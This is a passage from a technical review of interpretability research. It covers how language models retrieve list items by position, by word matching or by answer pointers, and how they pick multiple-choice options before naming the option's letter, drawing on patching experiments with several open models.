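Of the mechanisms studied so far, the lookback is the strongest evidence that a model chooses a place before it chooses a word. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the final token holds a place for nearly 20 layers before it holds the word. Patching in the final token's vector from a donor story at those layers made the model give the other drink in the original story. If the vector had already carried the word, the model would have given the donor's drink, so the result is hard to explain unless the vector carries a place. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, the heads that copy a name also make the final choice between the names, so it is difficult to find a point where the model has chosen only a place.

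The evidence also comes from several methods, including moving a vector along one direction and patching heads and whole vectors. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) finds that a subspace for such pairings keeps its overall structure when the text is shuffled, and that steering within that subspace still changes a model's answers in the same way.

This evidence is mainly about the split between selection and writing, and it doesn't show that selection ignores content. To find Carla's marker, the model has to match the word "Carla" in the question to the same word in the story. It uses rank in the next step, when it uses the marker to find the drink.

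The clearest results come from very short lists. Each story in the lookback experiments had two characters, and with two items "second" is the same as "last" and "not the first". A patch that switches between the two positions shows that the model tracks position, but not that it counts. Prakash and colleagues also used only stories that the model had answered correctly. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that both this study and the one by Feng and Steinhardt used only questions whose answer was the last item in a group, such as the drink or the country. The answer to "Who loves pie?" is an earlier item.

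With seven items, the position signal explains much less of the model's behaviour. In Llama 7B, Prakash and colleagues patched the position transmitters from donor lists altered in 11 ways and counted how often the answer moved to the predicted place.

| Change to the donor prompt | Answers at the predicted place |
|---|---|
| Extra words between an object and its box | 38% |
| No commas between clauses | 38% |
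| Unrelated text before the list | 35% |
| Three extra boxes named before the right clause | 20% |
| "Is not in" in the right clause | 18% |
| Box named before its object in the right clause | 16% |

All of these scores are well below 100%, although the model's 66% accuracy without any patch probably limits them. The pattern fits a count of clauses better than an index, since unrelated text does less harm than extra boxes. But the signal also seems to depend on how the clause relates the object to the box, which would not affect a pure order marker. Prakash and colleagues say more work is needed to characterise the signal.

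Evidence from longer lists weakens the account further. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that in lists of 20 items, the signal for a position near the middle spreads over neighbouring items, and that models compensate by also using the word in the question or a direct pointer to the answer.

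## Three ways of retrieving an item, and how models mix them

Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguish three mechanisms a model can use to retrieve the item paired with the word in a question, and only one of them uses an order marker. The mechanisms differ in the signal that the final token holds just before retrieval. In the positional mechanism, the signal is the rank of the group that the question is about, and the model retrieves the item from the group with that rank. In the lexical mechanism, the signal is the word in the question, and the model retrieves that word's partner. In the reflexive mechanism, the signal is a pointer to the answer token, which the model follows to that token's place in the prompt. The positional mechanism therefore selects by location, in the sense of rank, while the other two select by content, which comes from the question's word in the lexical mechanism and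 from the answer in the reflexive one.

The reflexive mechanism is useful when the answer comes before the word the question mentions, as when "Tim loves tea" is followed by "Who loves tea?" Attention runs only backwards, so the vector at "Tim" contains nothing about tea that a lexical search could find. Instead, the model can copy a pointer from "Tim" to "tea" as it reads, then follow it back to "Tim" when the question mentions tea.

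### One patch, three possible answers

On an ordinary prompt, all three mechanisms lead to the same answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated them with pairs of prompts like these:

- Original: "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" The answer is "tea".
- Donor: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" The answer is "pie".

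They copied the vector at the final token from the donor run into the original run. The donor's question is about Ann, who appears in the second clause of the donor prompt, and its answer is "pie". Each mechanism therefore carries a different signal into the original prompt and leads to a different item there.

| Signal in the patched vector | Where it leads in the original prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
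| Rank: second | "Joe loves jam" | jam |
| Word: Ann | "Ann loves ale" | ale |
| Pointer to "pie" | "Pete loves pie" | pie |
| None that the model uses | "Tim loves tea" | tea |

In the full experiments, the three predicted items could each stand anywhere in the list.

### Lists of twenty items

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on lists of 20 groups. They ran two tasks on all nine models and ten tasks on two of them. In nine of the ten tasks, each group has three members, as in "John fills a cup with beer", and any of the three can be the answer.

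They patched each model at the last layer before it retrieves the answer. In Gemma-2-2B, the final token holds the signals used for retrieval in layers 16 to 18, and the main results come from layer 18.

The positional mechanism almost always predicted the answer when the donor's rank was at the start or end of the list, but only about 20% of the time near the middle. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms accounted for many of the other answers. The reflexive mechanism was stronger when the question asked for the first member of the group, as expected from the backwards direction of attention. The lexical mechanism was stronger for the last member, and the models used both for the middle one.

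Many of the remaining answers matched none of the three predictions but clustered around the donor's rank. For example, a patch carrying "tenth" might produce the ninth or eleventh item. The 20% figure counts only exact matches, so it understates the influence of rank.

As Gur-Arieh and colleagues lengthened the list from 3 to 20 groups, the positional mechanism steadily lost accuracy for middle groups. Longer lists are also longer texts, so they repeated the test with filler that brought every prompt to the length of a 20-group list. The pattern hardly changed, which means that the number of groups matters more than the amount of text. A linear classifier was also less accurate at identifying the rank of middle groups from the model's vectors as the list grew.

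These percentages describe how a model resolves a conflict that the experimenters created. When they made the positional signal agree with the lexical or reflexive one, Gemma-2-2B consistently gave the answer that both signals indicated. A weak positional signal in the middle of a list therefore need not cause errors on ordinary prompts, where all the signals agree.

### A pointer or the answer itself

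The reflexive mechanism predicts "pie", which is also the donor's answer. The result would be the same if the model had already retrieved the word and the patch had copied it.

To tell these apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the donor so that Ann loves cod, a word that is not in the original prompt. A vector that held the finished answer would still make the model produce "cod", whereas a pointer would have no target in the original prompt. When they patched at the last layer before retrieval, the model did not answer "cod".

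When the researchers patched one layer later, the model answered "cod", so it wasn't suppressing answers that were missing from its prompt. In another test, they patched the usual vector but blocked the final token from attending to the target in the original prompt. The model could then no longer give the reflexive answer, but the same block made no difference when the patch came from the following layer.

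With the target of the lexical or reflexive signal missing, the model fell back on rank, and its answers scattered around the donor's position.

At one layer the final token holds only the information needed to find the answer, and by the next layer it holds the answer itself. This strengthens the case that a model selects a source before it writes a token. Unlike the stories in the lookback experiments, these lists have 20 groups, and any member of a group can be the answer.

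The reflexive pointer also complicates the idea that the model first selects a position and then retrieves the token there. The pointer from the donor leads to "pie" in the original prompt even though "pie" has moved from the second clause to the third, so the pointer must carry information specific to that token. In this case, the token is determined before the model reads from the source position, but the model must still read from that position to produce the token.

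The lexical and reflexive signals also take different routes to the final token. The word in the question can supply the lexical signal by itself, but the reflexive pointer has to come from the list. For questions that rely on the reflexive mechanism, Gur-Arieh and colleagues blocked the queried word from attending to its own earlier mention in the list and to the token after that mention in layers 8 to 12, which reduced accuracy to 6%. For questions about the middle member of a group, they blocked the queried word from attending to any list item in any layer, and accuracy was still 90%.

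### A formula for the mixture

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a formula that predicts how a patched model will divide its probability among the 20 candidate items. Let *p*, *l* and *r* be the ranks to which the positional, lexical and reflexive signals lead. The predicted logit of the item at rank *i* is

*Y*ᵢ = *w*_pos · N(*i*; *p*, *σ*(*p*)²) + *w*_lex(*l*) · [*i* = *l*] + *w*_ref(*r*) · [*i* = *r*].

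The first term is a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on *p*. Each bracket is 1 if the equation inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so the other two terms each raise the logit of a single item. The width of the bell curve depends on the rank:

*σ*(*p*) = *α*(*p*/*n*)² + *β*(*p*/*n*) + *γ*,

where *n* is the number of items. The weights and the three coefficients come from fitting the formula to data. For 20 items that makes 44 fitted numbers, since the lexical and reflexive terms have a separate weight for each rank.

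A narrower curve has a higher peak, so the same weights can give different results at the edge and in the middle. In an invented example, *w*_pos is 10 and the lexical signal adds 3 to the logit of an item far from *p*. If *σ* is 0.5, as it might be near the edge, the positional term adds about 8.0 to the item at *p* and 1.1 to its neighbour. The item at *p* is then about 145 times as likely as the lexical item. If *σ* is 3, the positional term barely distinguishes the item at *p* from its neighbour (it adds 1.33 and 1.26), and the lexical item is about five times as likely as the item at *p*.

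To fit the formula, the researchers ran 150 patches for each of the 8,000 combinations of *p*, *l* and *r*. They turned the logits of the 20 candidates into probabilities for each patch, then averaged the probabilities over each combination's 150 patches. They used 70% of the averages for fitting and divided the rest between validation and testing.

They measured the fit by Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 for two identical distributions and 0 for two that don't overlap. It is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B on sentences such as "John performed rock music on the piano":

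| Version of the formula | First member asked for | Middle member | Last member |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without the positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| All three, with a single peak for position | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Bell curve for position alone | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
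| Single peak for position alone | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every item | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full formula scores 0.95 on average, compared with 0.44 for a single peak at the donor's rank and 0.50 for a uniform guess. Removing the lexical term lowers the score most when the answer is the last member of its group, and removing the reflexive term lowers it most when the answer is the first. Both effects match the patching results.

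### How much the fit proves

The contrast between 0.95 and 0.44 exaggerates the gain from adding the two content mechanisms. The version that scores 0.44 puts all the probability on one item, which greatly lowers its similarity score. If a model gave that item 20% of its probability, the score would be only 0.39. When the formula lets position alone spread the probability across items, the average score is 0.76. Adding the content terms raises this to 0.95, a substantial improvement but less than half of the original gap.

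For Qwen2.5-7B on the same task, a single peak scores between 0.53 and 0.56, about the same as a uniform guess, so it is not always worse than guessing. The spreading version of position alone scores 0.78 to 0.86, so rank seems to explain more of Qwen's behaviour than of Gemma's.

The averaging limits what the formula can show about any one prompt. If the model gave "jam" a probability of 1 on half the prompts in a set and "ale" a probability of 1 on the other half, each word would average 0.5. The averages would be the same if the model gave each word a probability of 0.5 on every prompt. A good fit to the averages therefore can't show whether a model mixes its signals on each prompt or relies on different signals for different prompts.

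The formula also adds the three terms independently, while Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that the signals boost and suppress one another. When the lexical and positional signals led to nearby items, the lexical contribution to the logits grew and the positional one shrank. When the lexical and reflexive signals led to nearby items, the lexical contribution shrank. The formula leaves out these interactions because none of its terms depends on the distance between the items that two signals lead to. Its high score means that the interactions have little effect on the averaged probabilities, but it is still an incomplete description of the computation.

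*Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) looked at individual pairs of prompts instead of averages. The researchers gave Gemma-2-2B lists of ten groups and patched between prompts in both directions. A pair passed if each patch produced the item that the positional mechanism predicts. Only 24% of pairs passed. An algorithm then searched for a large set of prompts in which nearly every pair passes, and found one made up mostly of questions about the first three groups and the last.

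Keeping only questions about those four groups raised the share of passing pairs to 81%. Selecting prompts with a classifier that used features of the model's internal vectors raised it to 97%. Something besides rank may therefore affect how well the positional account works on a given prompt, although the classifier may also have chosen a narrower set. The positional mechanism explains some prompts almost completely and others poorly, a difference that is lost in an average accuracy.

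### Two signals in the same heads

The patches at the final token replace a whole vector, so they can't show whether rank and word identity occupy separate directions. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) looked for such directions inside individual attention heads. They gave Llama 3.1 8B lists of nine objects in boxes and chose the nine heads that most reliably attended to the correct box.

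To find the directions for rank, the researchers averaged the products of query and key coordinates over cases in which the box had the same rank as the object in the question, then subtracted the same average for boxes with other ranks. The difference is the part of the query–key match that depends on rank, which usually occupied two or three dimensions. For word identity, they compared the correct box with the box for a different object. The part that depends on word identity usually occupied nine or ten dimensions.

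They then swapped the coordinates in these dimensions between the key at the correct box and the key at another box. Swapping either the rank or the word coordinates moved some attention to the other box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random dimensions did almost nothing. They tested the rank directions with questions about objects that weren't used to find those directions, so the directions don't depend on a particular word.

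This is good evidence that location and content use distinct directions inside shared heads. The swaps changed only the keys, so they affected which sources the heads selected without changing the values those sources would contribute. However, Lee and colleagues measured attention, not the model's answers, and the two signals left part of the attention score unexplained. Their method also finds only signals that researchers define in advance.

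### Adding ordinary text

Because ordinary writing rarely lists 20 clauses in a row, Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested less artificial prompts by inserting filler sentences, such as "this is a known fact", between the groups. Gemma-2-2B's mixture of mechanisms changed little over a tenfold increase in length. With still more filler, the lexical mechanism weakened, and the share of answers at or near the donor's rank rose slightly.

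The rank signal also became less precise. With 10,000 tokens of filler, it was almost absent from the first half of the list, apart from the first group, and remained stronger in the second half. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that the weaker lexical mechanism and the noisier positional one may explain why language models tend to overlook information in the middle of long texts, though they didn't test this directly. In a separate check, randomly varying each clause's wording, as in "the toy ended up in box B", did not change the pattern.

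### How position encoding changes the mixture

All nine of those models apply RoPE, the rotation of queries and keys by position, in the same way in every layer. Many newer models vary it between layers. Some layers attend only to a window of nearby tokens, while others attend to the whole text and use a slower rotation, a partial one or none at all. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) asked whether this variation changes how models retrieve items.

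They applied the same patching test to 22 models from eight families, 13 with uniform RoPE and nine hybrids. They tested each model on 29 combinations of task and question, with 1,000 samples per combination and 20 groups per list. They summarised the results with a positional ratio, the number of positional answers divided by the combined number of lexical and reflexive answers. The ratio was at least 0.59 for every uniform model and at most 0.53 for every hybrid. The table shows the outcomes for some of the models as percentages of all samples.

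| Model | Encoding | Positional | Lexical | Reflexive | Another item | No effect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | Uniform | 46.0 | 8.4 | 16.4 | 21.9 | 7.3 | 1.85 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Uniform | 29.1 | 21.9 | 21.7 | 25.4 | 1.9 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Uniform | 24.1 | 23.1 | 17.4 | 27.4 | 8.0 | 0.59 |
| Command R7B | Hybrid | 21.8 | 23.8 | 17.5 | 30.8 | 6.1 | 0.53 |
| SmolLM3 3B | Hybrid | 18.6 | 16.1 | 21.9 | 40.6 | 2.7 | 0.49 |
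| Gemma 4 12B | Hybrid | 12.7 | 15.1 | 25.4 | 6.5 | 40.3 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 4 2B | Hybrid | 17.1 | 33.1 | 28.0 | 18.8 | 3.0 | 0.28 |

The positional mechanism was the most common of the three in every uniform model but in none of the hybrids. Only four of the 13 uniform models, however, used it more often than the two content mechanisms combined, so "mainly positional" is too strong a description for most of them.

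The boundary between the groups is also narrow. It separates models on the pooled results but not on every task, and it depends on excluding answers that fit no mechanism. In the earlier study, those answers were mostly near misses around the positional item. Counting them as positional here would make the ratio 1.56 for SmolLM3 and only 1.25 for Gemma 2 9B, and the groups would overlap. The hybrids would still tend to have lower ratios because on average they gave fewer unclassified answers than the uniform models (21% of samples versus 31%).

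Three models that replace most of their attention layers with other kinds of layer don't fit the pattern either. Their ratios were 0.59, 0.60 and 0.72, within the range of the uniform models. One of them, Granite-4.0-H 1B, has no position encoding in its attention layers. In two of the three models, nearly half of the answers matched none of the three mechanisms, so there may be a fourth way of retrieving items.

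### Changing only the position encoding

The 22 models differ in more than position encoding, including in their training data. For a cleaner comparison, Enouen and Galhotra used models of 665 million parameters that another group had trained with the same settings. The first version has full attention and RoPE in every layer. In the second, half of the layers are local and attend to a window of 128 tokens. The third also has local layers, but has no RoPE in the layers that attend to the whole text.

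They patched the final token at layer 15, using lists of 20 objects in boxes. They also trained linear classifiers on the vector at each box to predict the box's rank in the list and the object paired with it. These results are for models trained on texts of up to 16,000 tokens.

| Version | Positional | Lexical | Reflexive | Ratio | Rank read correctly | Object read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
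| RoPE in every layer | 17.6% | 56.6% | 1.6% | 0.30 | 94.8% | 99.0% |
| Local layers, RoPE in every layer | 19.4% | 46.6% | 2.1% | 0.40 | 91.6% | 98.8% |
| Local layers, RoPE only in those | 10.0% | 68.6% | 1.4% | 0.14 | 82.7% | 99.4% |

Local layers alone did not reduce the positional ratio, but removing RoPE from the remaining layers cut it to less than half. After further training on texts of 32,000 tokens, the ratios were 0.26, 0.27 and 0.13. This comparison is the best evidence that position encoding itself affects the mixture, although it covers only one small model of each kind.

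The model with uniform RoPE was itself mostly lexical on this task, giving more than three lexical answers for every positional one. The experiment shows a change in the strength of the positional mechanism, but doesn't reproduce the change in the most common mechanism seen among the 22 models. The task may be part of the reason, because the box comes after the object in each clause, which favours lexical retrieval.

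Enouen and Galhotra propose that the third version has trouble forming order markers. Its local layers receive positions but attend to only 128 tokens, while its global layers attend to the whole text but receive no positions. The lower accuracy in reading rank fits this explanation, but they didn't intervene on the markers to test it. If the explanation is right, a wider window should weaken the shift towards content, which future experiments could check.

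### Finding every match or the right one

The same three versions differ in what they can retrieve from long texts. Enouen and Galhotra tested them on RULER, a benchmark of 13 long-text tasks, most of which hide keys and values in unrelated text. In two of these tasks, the model must return several values. The researchers also wrote a task with four keys of four words each, such as "daughter-others-prop-sudo", in which the model must return the value for one key and ignore the other three. The scores are percentages for the models trained on 16,000 tokens.

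| Version | RULER, all tasks | Several values for one key | Values for several keys | One key of four, no words shared | One key of four, two words shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE in every layer | 47.1 | 35.0 | 35.0 | 97.0 | 84.6 |
| Local layers, RoPE in every layer | 47.2 | 44.0 | 38.4 | 92.6 | 75.4 |
| Local layers, RoPE only in those | 58.3 | 80.8 | 85.7 | 88.2 | 57.4 |

The third version is much better at returning several values but worse at picking one key from similar ones. Enouen and Galhotra attribute both results to its greater reliance on content. A model that matches words well should find everything relevant, but it should also be more likely to pick a wrong key that shares words with the right one.

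The second version is a problem for this account because it was also worse than the first at picking one key, although its positional ratio was higher. At 32,000 tokens, about half of its wrong answers contained none of the four values and were mostly repetitive text, so it seems to fail for a different reason. Most of the third version's errors (82% to 94%) were values from competing keys, as the account predicts, but so were most of the first version's (76% to 94%). The third version makes the same kind of mistake as the first, but more often.

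The evidence for the trade-off is therefore a correlation across three architectures. Removing RoPE from the global layers could affect both the patching results and the retrieval scores without one causing the other. A stronger test would be to weaken the order markers inside the first version and see whether it then confuses similar keys.

### The effect of training data

A model's mixture can also change while its architecture stays the same. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-layer transformer to find the item associated with a coloured shape in lists of up to eight shapes. They found that its last layer relied almost entirely on rank. The model was perfect on lists of up to eight but got only 37.2% right on longer ones.

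They then trained the same model on pictures of the shapes, followed by a mixture of pictures and text. It now relied mostly on content, even for lists given as text, and its accuracy on longer text lists rose to 69.5%. Buzeta and colleagues argue that pictures discourage the use of rank because a shape's place in an image doesn't reliably match the order of tokens. Pictures also take up many tokens, so the model was trained on a wider range of positions. To test the effect of this wider range, they added meaningless tokens to the text-only training. Accuracy rose to 57.5%, which accounts for part of the gain. The resulting mix of retrieval methods varied with the image encoder and even with the random starting weights.

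Li and Webb (2026) argue more broadly that data matters in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*. They trained networks to continue patterns such as ABA or ABB with arbitrary tokens. They call a mechanism symbolic if it represents the role A or B regardless of which token fills it. Such a mechanism is closer to an order marker than to selection by content. To test for it, they swapped the average vectors for the two roles inside the model and counted how often the answer changed to fit the other pattern. The rate was 5% for models trained with a vocabulary of 100 tokens and close to 100% for those trained with 500 or more.

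Changing the architecture had much less effect. Li and Webb didn't alter the position encoding in these comparisons, so their result is compatible with that of Enouen and Galhotra. In one comparison, Li and Webb forced each attention head to use a single matrix for its queries, keys and values, and the swap still changed the answer every time. So on this simple task, a transformer could learn to represent roles separately from tokens without separate matrices for choosing where to read and what to take from there.

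## Choosing a multiple-choice option and naming its letter

When a model retrieves an item from a list, the word it outputs is part of the list entry it has to find. In a multiple-choice question, the model has to work out which option is right and then output that option's label, usually a letter unrelated to the option's meaning. Experimenters can therefore move an option to another position or give it another label, and see whether an internal signal changes with the position or the label.

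Moving the options is not enough. With the usual labels, the second option is always B, and B is also the second letter of the alphabet, so a signal for "second option" and a signal for "the letter B" lead to the same answer. Only changing the labels can distinguish them. Suppose a question states that an object is grey and asks for its colour:

| Prompt | Options | Right slot | Right label |
|---|---|---|---|
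| Original | A white, B grey, C black, D brown | 2 | B |
| Reordered | A white, B black, C grey, D brown | 3 | C |
| New labels | Q white, Z grey, R black, X brown | 2 | Z |
| Permuted labels | C white, A grey, D black, B brown | 2 | A |

### Correct-letter heads in Chinchilla

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues studied Chinchilla, a 2022 Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers of 64 heads. They used six topics from MMLU, a large benchmark of exam-style questions.

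Naming the letter appears to be a separate skill. Across the whole benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla scored 26% when it had to name the letter, about the same as guessing, but 32% when the researchers scored it on the text of the options. The full model scored 68% on letters and 65% on text.

Lieberum and colleagues measured how much each component of the full model directly raises the logit of the correct letter relative to the other letters. 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. Copying these components' outputs from a donor prompt with a different answer recovered most of the model's performance on the donor's letter.

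The most important of these components are the correct-letter heads, which attend from the final token to the label of the right option and raise that letter's logit. The label comes before the option's text, so the vector at the label can't contain that text, and the heads must get information about which option is right from elsewhere. Preliminary evidence suggests that other heads, called content gatherers, provide it. These attend from the final token to the text of the right option, and the correct-letter heads use the result in their queries. As in GPT-2 small's name-repeating circuit, earlier heads influence which position the later heads attend to, and the later heads copy the token from that position.

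A head could also find the right label without this help, because labels can carry information about earlier options. It would give no attention to labels that come after the right answer, and among the rest it would attend more to labels with more wrong options before them. If the third option is right, A has no wrong options before it, B has one and C has two, while D comes after the right answer, so C gets the most attention. Lieberum and colleagues think one head may do something like this.

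### An "Nth item" signal that only partly generalises

To find out what the correct-letter heads match on, Lieberum and colleagues subtracted the average query and key and used singular value decomposition to find the main directions in what remained. Three dimensions captured 65–80% of the variation. They then computed attention weights from these dimensions on a donor prompt and copied only the weights into the original run. This changed which label the heads attended to but not the information they would copy from each label, and it worked as well as computing the weights from the full queries and keys.

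The small number of dimensions doesn't reveal whether the heads use rank or letter identity, since four clusters always fit in three dimensions once their mean is removed. The researchers proposed that the dimensions encode "Nth item in an enumeration" and tested this by changing the prompts:

- Changing the punctuation between options, or removing the opening sentence, made little difference.
- With random capital letters as labels, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the loss, a measure of how improbable the model finds the right letter.
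- With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla did poorly even without an intervention, and the correct-letter heads seemed not to help.

For random letters, the queries and keys pointed in roughly the same directions as before but were shorter. The heads therefore seem to use both a general signal for rank and something specific to A, B, C and D. A token's index in the text can't explain the results, because the original and donor prompts had different lengths.

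The model appears to fail with number labels because the heads don't select them. In an informal check, the values at those labels seemed intact, but the heads gave them almost no attention.

Other parts of the circuit are specific to particular letters. Some heads mostly attend to the same letter whichever option is right, and most of the 13 MLP layers strongly help only one or two letters. The model's general ability to name the right option therefore comes from both general and letter-specific components.

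*Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) describes similar heads, which select an option's label based on the option's meaning and copy it. Its main score compares queries and keys before RoPE rotates them. This removes the effect of distance but not of any order information already in the vectors, so the score can't rule out that the heads select by rank.

### Changing the order and the labels separately

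In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) varied the order and labels of the answer options they gave to three smaller open models (Olmo 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B). They copied the vector at the final token from one version of a question into another, one layer at a time.

When Wiegreffe and colleagues reordered the options, which changes both the slot and the letter of the correct answer, Olmo began to give the donor's answer at layer 24. A single attention head in that layer was responsible. When they kept the correct answer in the same slot and changed only the labels, Olmo switched to the donor's label at layer 29. In a footnote, they suggest that layer 24 may encode the position and layer 29 the label at that position.

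The delay is evidence that the vector at layer 24 does not yet contain the finished label. But it might contain a familiar letter, such as A, which later layers convert into the label used in the prompt. Another experiment makes this a serious possibility. The researchers used the vector at each layer to score vocabulary tokens, as if the model had stopped there. When the labels were Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and Qwen first gave noticeable probability to A, B, C or D. Olmo switched abruptly to the correct labels at layer 29, and Qwen did so at layer 23.

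These models may choose a familiar letter first and then replace it. Alternatively, the signal for "first option" may point in a similar direction to the output vector for "A", so a position looks like a letter when the signal is converted into token scores. The conversion can't distinguish these explanations because it changes nothing in the model. With the labels 1 to 4, the scores for A to D stayed negligible, yet the label still took over at layer 29. This is some evidence against the idea that the models always have to choose a familiar letter first and then replace it.

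The components that name the letter in Olmo are fairly distinct from the head that first carries the choice. Attention in layers 26, 27 and 29 widened the gap between the right letter's score and the others, mostly through a few heads in each layer. The MLP layers raised the scores of all four letters together.

### When slot and label predict different answers

A stricter test changes both the slot and the labels. Suppose the donor prompt for the grey-object question is "Q white, Z black, R grey, X brown", so the correct option is third and its label is R. If the patch carries the slot, the model should answer "C", the third label in the original prompt. If the patch carries the label, the model should answer "R". If the patch has no effect, the answer remains "B".

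*MIB* includes this test, along with pairs of prompts that differ only in the right slot or only in the labels. It trains one subspace to carry the slot and another to carry the label, and compares each with replacing the whole vector. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the prediction, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Questions and model | Slot, subspace | Slot, whole vector | Label, subspace | Label, whole vector |
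|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours, Gemma 2 2B | 77 (93) | 44 (77) | 95 (97) | 61 (100) |
| Colours, Llama 3.1 8B | 77 (91) | 46 (68) | 94 (100) | 77 (100) |
| Colours, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 78 (100) | 49 (99) | 86 (95) | 35 (99) |
| Science, Gemma 2 2B | 76 (88) | 43 (74) | 88 (94) | 63 (100) |
| Science, Llama 3.1 8B | 74 (84) | 47 (72) | 88 (99) | 68 (100) |

The slot scores average over all three kinds of pair, so even a patch with no effect would score about 33%, since the slot account predicts no change when only the labels differ. A patch that carried only the label would also score about 33%, because both accounts predict the same answer when only the slot differs. The trained subspaces score well above 33%, which is strong evidence that the models represent the slot in a form that can be changed without also copying the donor's label.

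In Gemma, the slot subspace works in the middle layers, first at the correct label and then at the final token. This fits a model that finds a slot and then looks up its label. The high label scores are less informative because the researchers could patch at the label itself, which contains its own identity, and at the final token in the last layer, which must contain the answer.

The two subspaces may also overlap. The researchers trained them separately, giving the slot 16 dimensions and the label half of the residual stream. The colour task had only about 100 examples. Linear subspaces carry the usual risk of an illusory effect, and they may also miss part of the signal, since *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements from non-linear methods on this part of the benchmark.

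### Reading the slot before the letter

The model has read every option before the final token, so it may have already made its decision by then. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) looked for the decision earlier in the prompt, using Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. They trained linear classifiers to predict the correct option from the residual stream after the last option and at the tokens of "Answer: (". During training, each slot always had the same letter. They then permuted the letters without moving the options or retraining the classifiers.

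After the last option, the classifiers in middle layers still identified the correct slot but not its new letter. Near the final token, those in late layers identified the letter but not the slot, so the slot is available before the letter.

It is less clear whether the models use the early signal. Wong and colleagues patched only the directions that the classifiers read. Patching them after the last option had almost no effect on the answer, while patching them at the final token had a large effect. The early signal may be a by-product, or the models may use the information in a different form.

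A simpler signal did have an early effect. Wong and colleagues found a direction at the line break after each option that separates right options from wrong ones. They ran a prompt, then swapped either the letters or the texts of the right option and a wrong one. They patched the run on the changed prompt by copying in the original run's value along this direction. The effect depended heavily on how they matched options between the two prompts. The scores below are 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it fully restores the original letter's logit.

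| Model | What was exchanged | Options matched by text | Options matched by letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Letters | −0.01 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Texts | −0.28 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3 8B | Letters | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 8B | Texts | 0.00 | 0.38 |

Wong and colleagues interpret this as a signal tied to the letter, but a mark for "this option is correct" would produce much the same pattern. The option with the correct text is correct in both runs, so copying its mark to the same text changes nothing. Copying the mark to the option that now has the original letter makes that option look correct, and the model names its letter. On this reading, the model marks an option before naming it, but the mark needn't contain a letter or a slot number.

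The two models also differ in how they represent the labels. When Wong and colleagues permuted the letters, the main directions of variation at the labels still largely followed list order in Llama but changed substantially in Qwen. Qwen seems to mix an option's place in the list with its letter's place in the alphabet.

### Preferring a slot or a letter

Language models often favour one option regardless of its content. If choosing an option and naming its letter are separate steps, this bias could arise in either. When the options are relabelled, a preference for a position in the list should stay at that position, while a preference for a letter should move with it.

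Many evaluations can't distinguish a preference for a position from a preference for a letter. The system in *PageRecall* (2026) answered D on 22 of 50 questions, about twice as often as expected, but D was also the last option. Its developers moved the option texts between labels and took a majority vote, which can reduce either bias without showing which one was present. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges the same limitation after moving the right answer between A, B, C and D. *MM-SystemOneBias* (2026) changes the labels while keeping the options in order, which is more informative.

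The source of the bias is disputed. *GYROval* (2026) cites an experiment in which permuting the labels revealed a stronger preference for label tokens than for positions. It also cites a report of bias towards recent options. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) studied a related task, in which models wrote questions instead of answering them. It found that removing the labels strengthened the models' preference for putting the right answer first, so labels can't be the whole explanation in that task.

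Some evidence from inside models suggests that the bias comes from the letter. Wiegreffe and colleagues report that Li and Gao (2024) substantially reduced GPT-2's preference for "A" by changing a single vector in an MLP layer. This shows that a bias can come from writing the letter, but it is weak evidence about models that can do the task, since GPT-2 small answered only 6% of *MIB*'s colour questions correctly. Wiegreffe and colleagues also saw an early preference for "A" at layer 20 of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and suggest it may reflect how common the token is.

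Labels may also affect selection. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) examined heads that copy option labels in models that answer questions about images. Accuracy was higher with the sets of labels that these heads attended to more decisively. This correlation doesn't establish that weaker attention causes the errors.

The interventions in *MIB* and by Wong and colleagues support the view that models choose an option before naming its letter, but neither study tested whether biased answers arise in the same way. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) separates two components of option bias using only output scores and leaves their internal causes to future work. Researchers could investigate those causes by patching the slot subspace on questions that a model gets wrong because of bias. Correcting the slot should also correct the letter if the bias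 arises when the model selects an option, but the bias should remain if it arises when the model writes the letter.

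## Predictions that are not copied from the prompt

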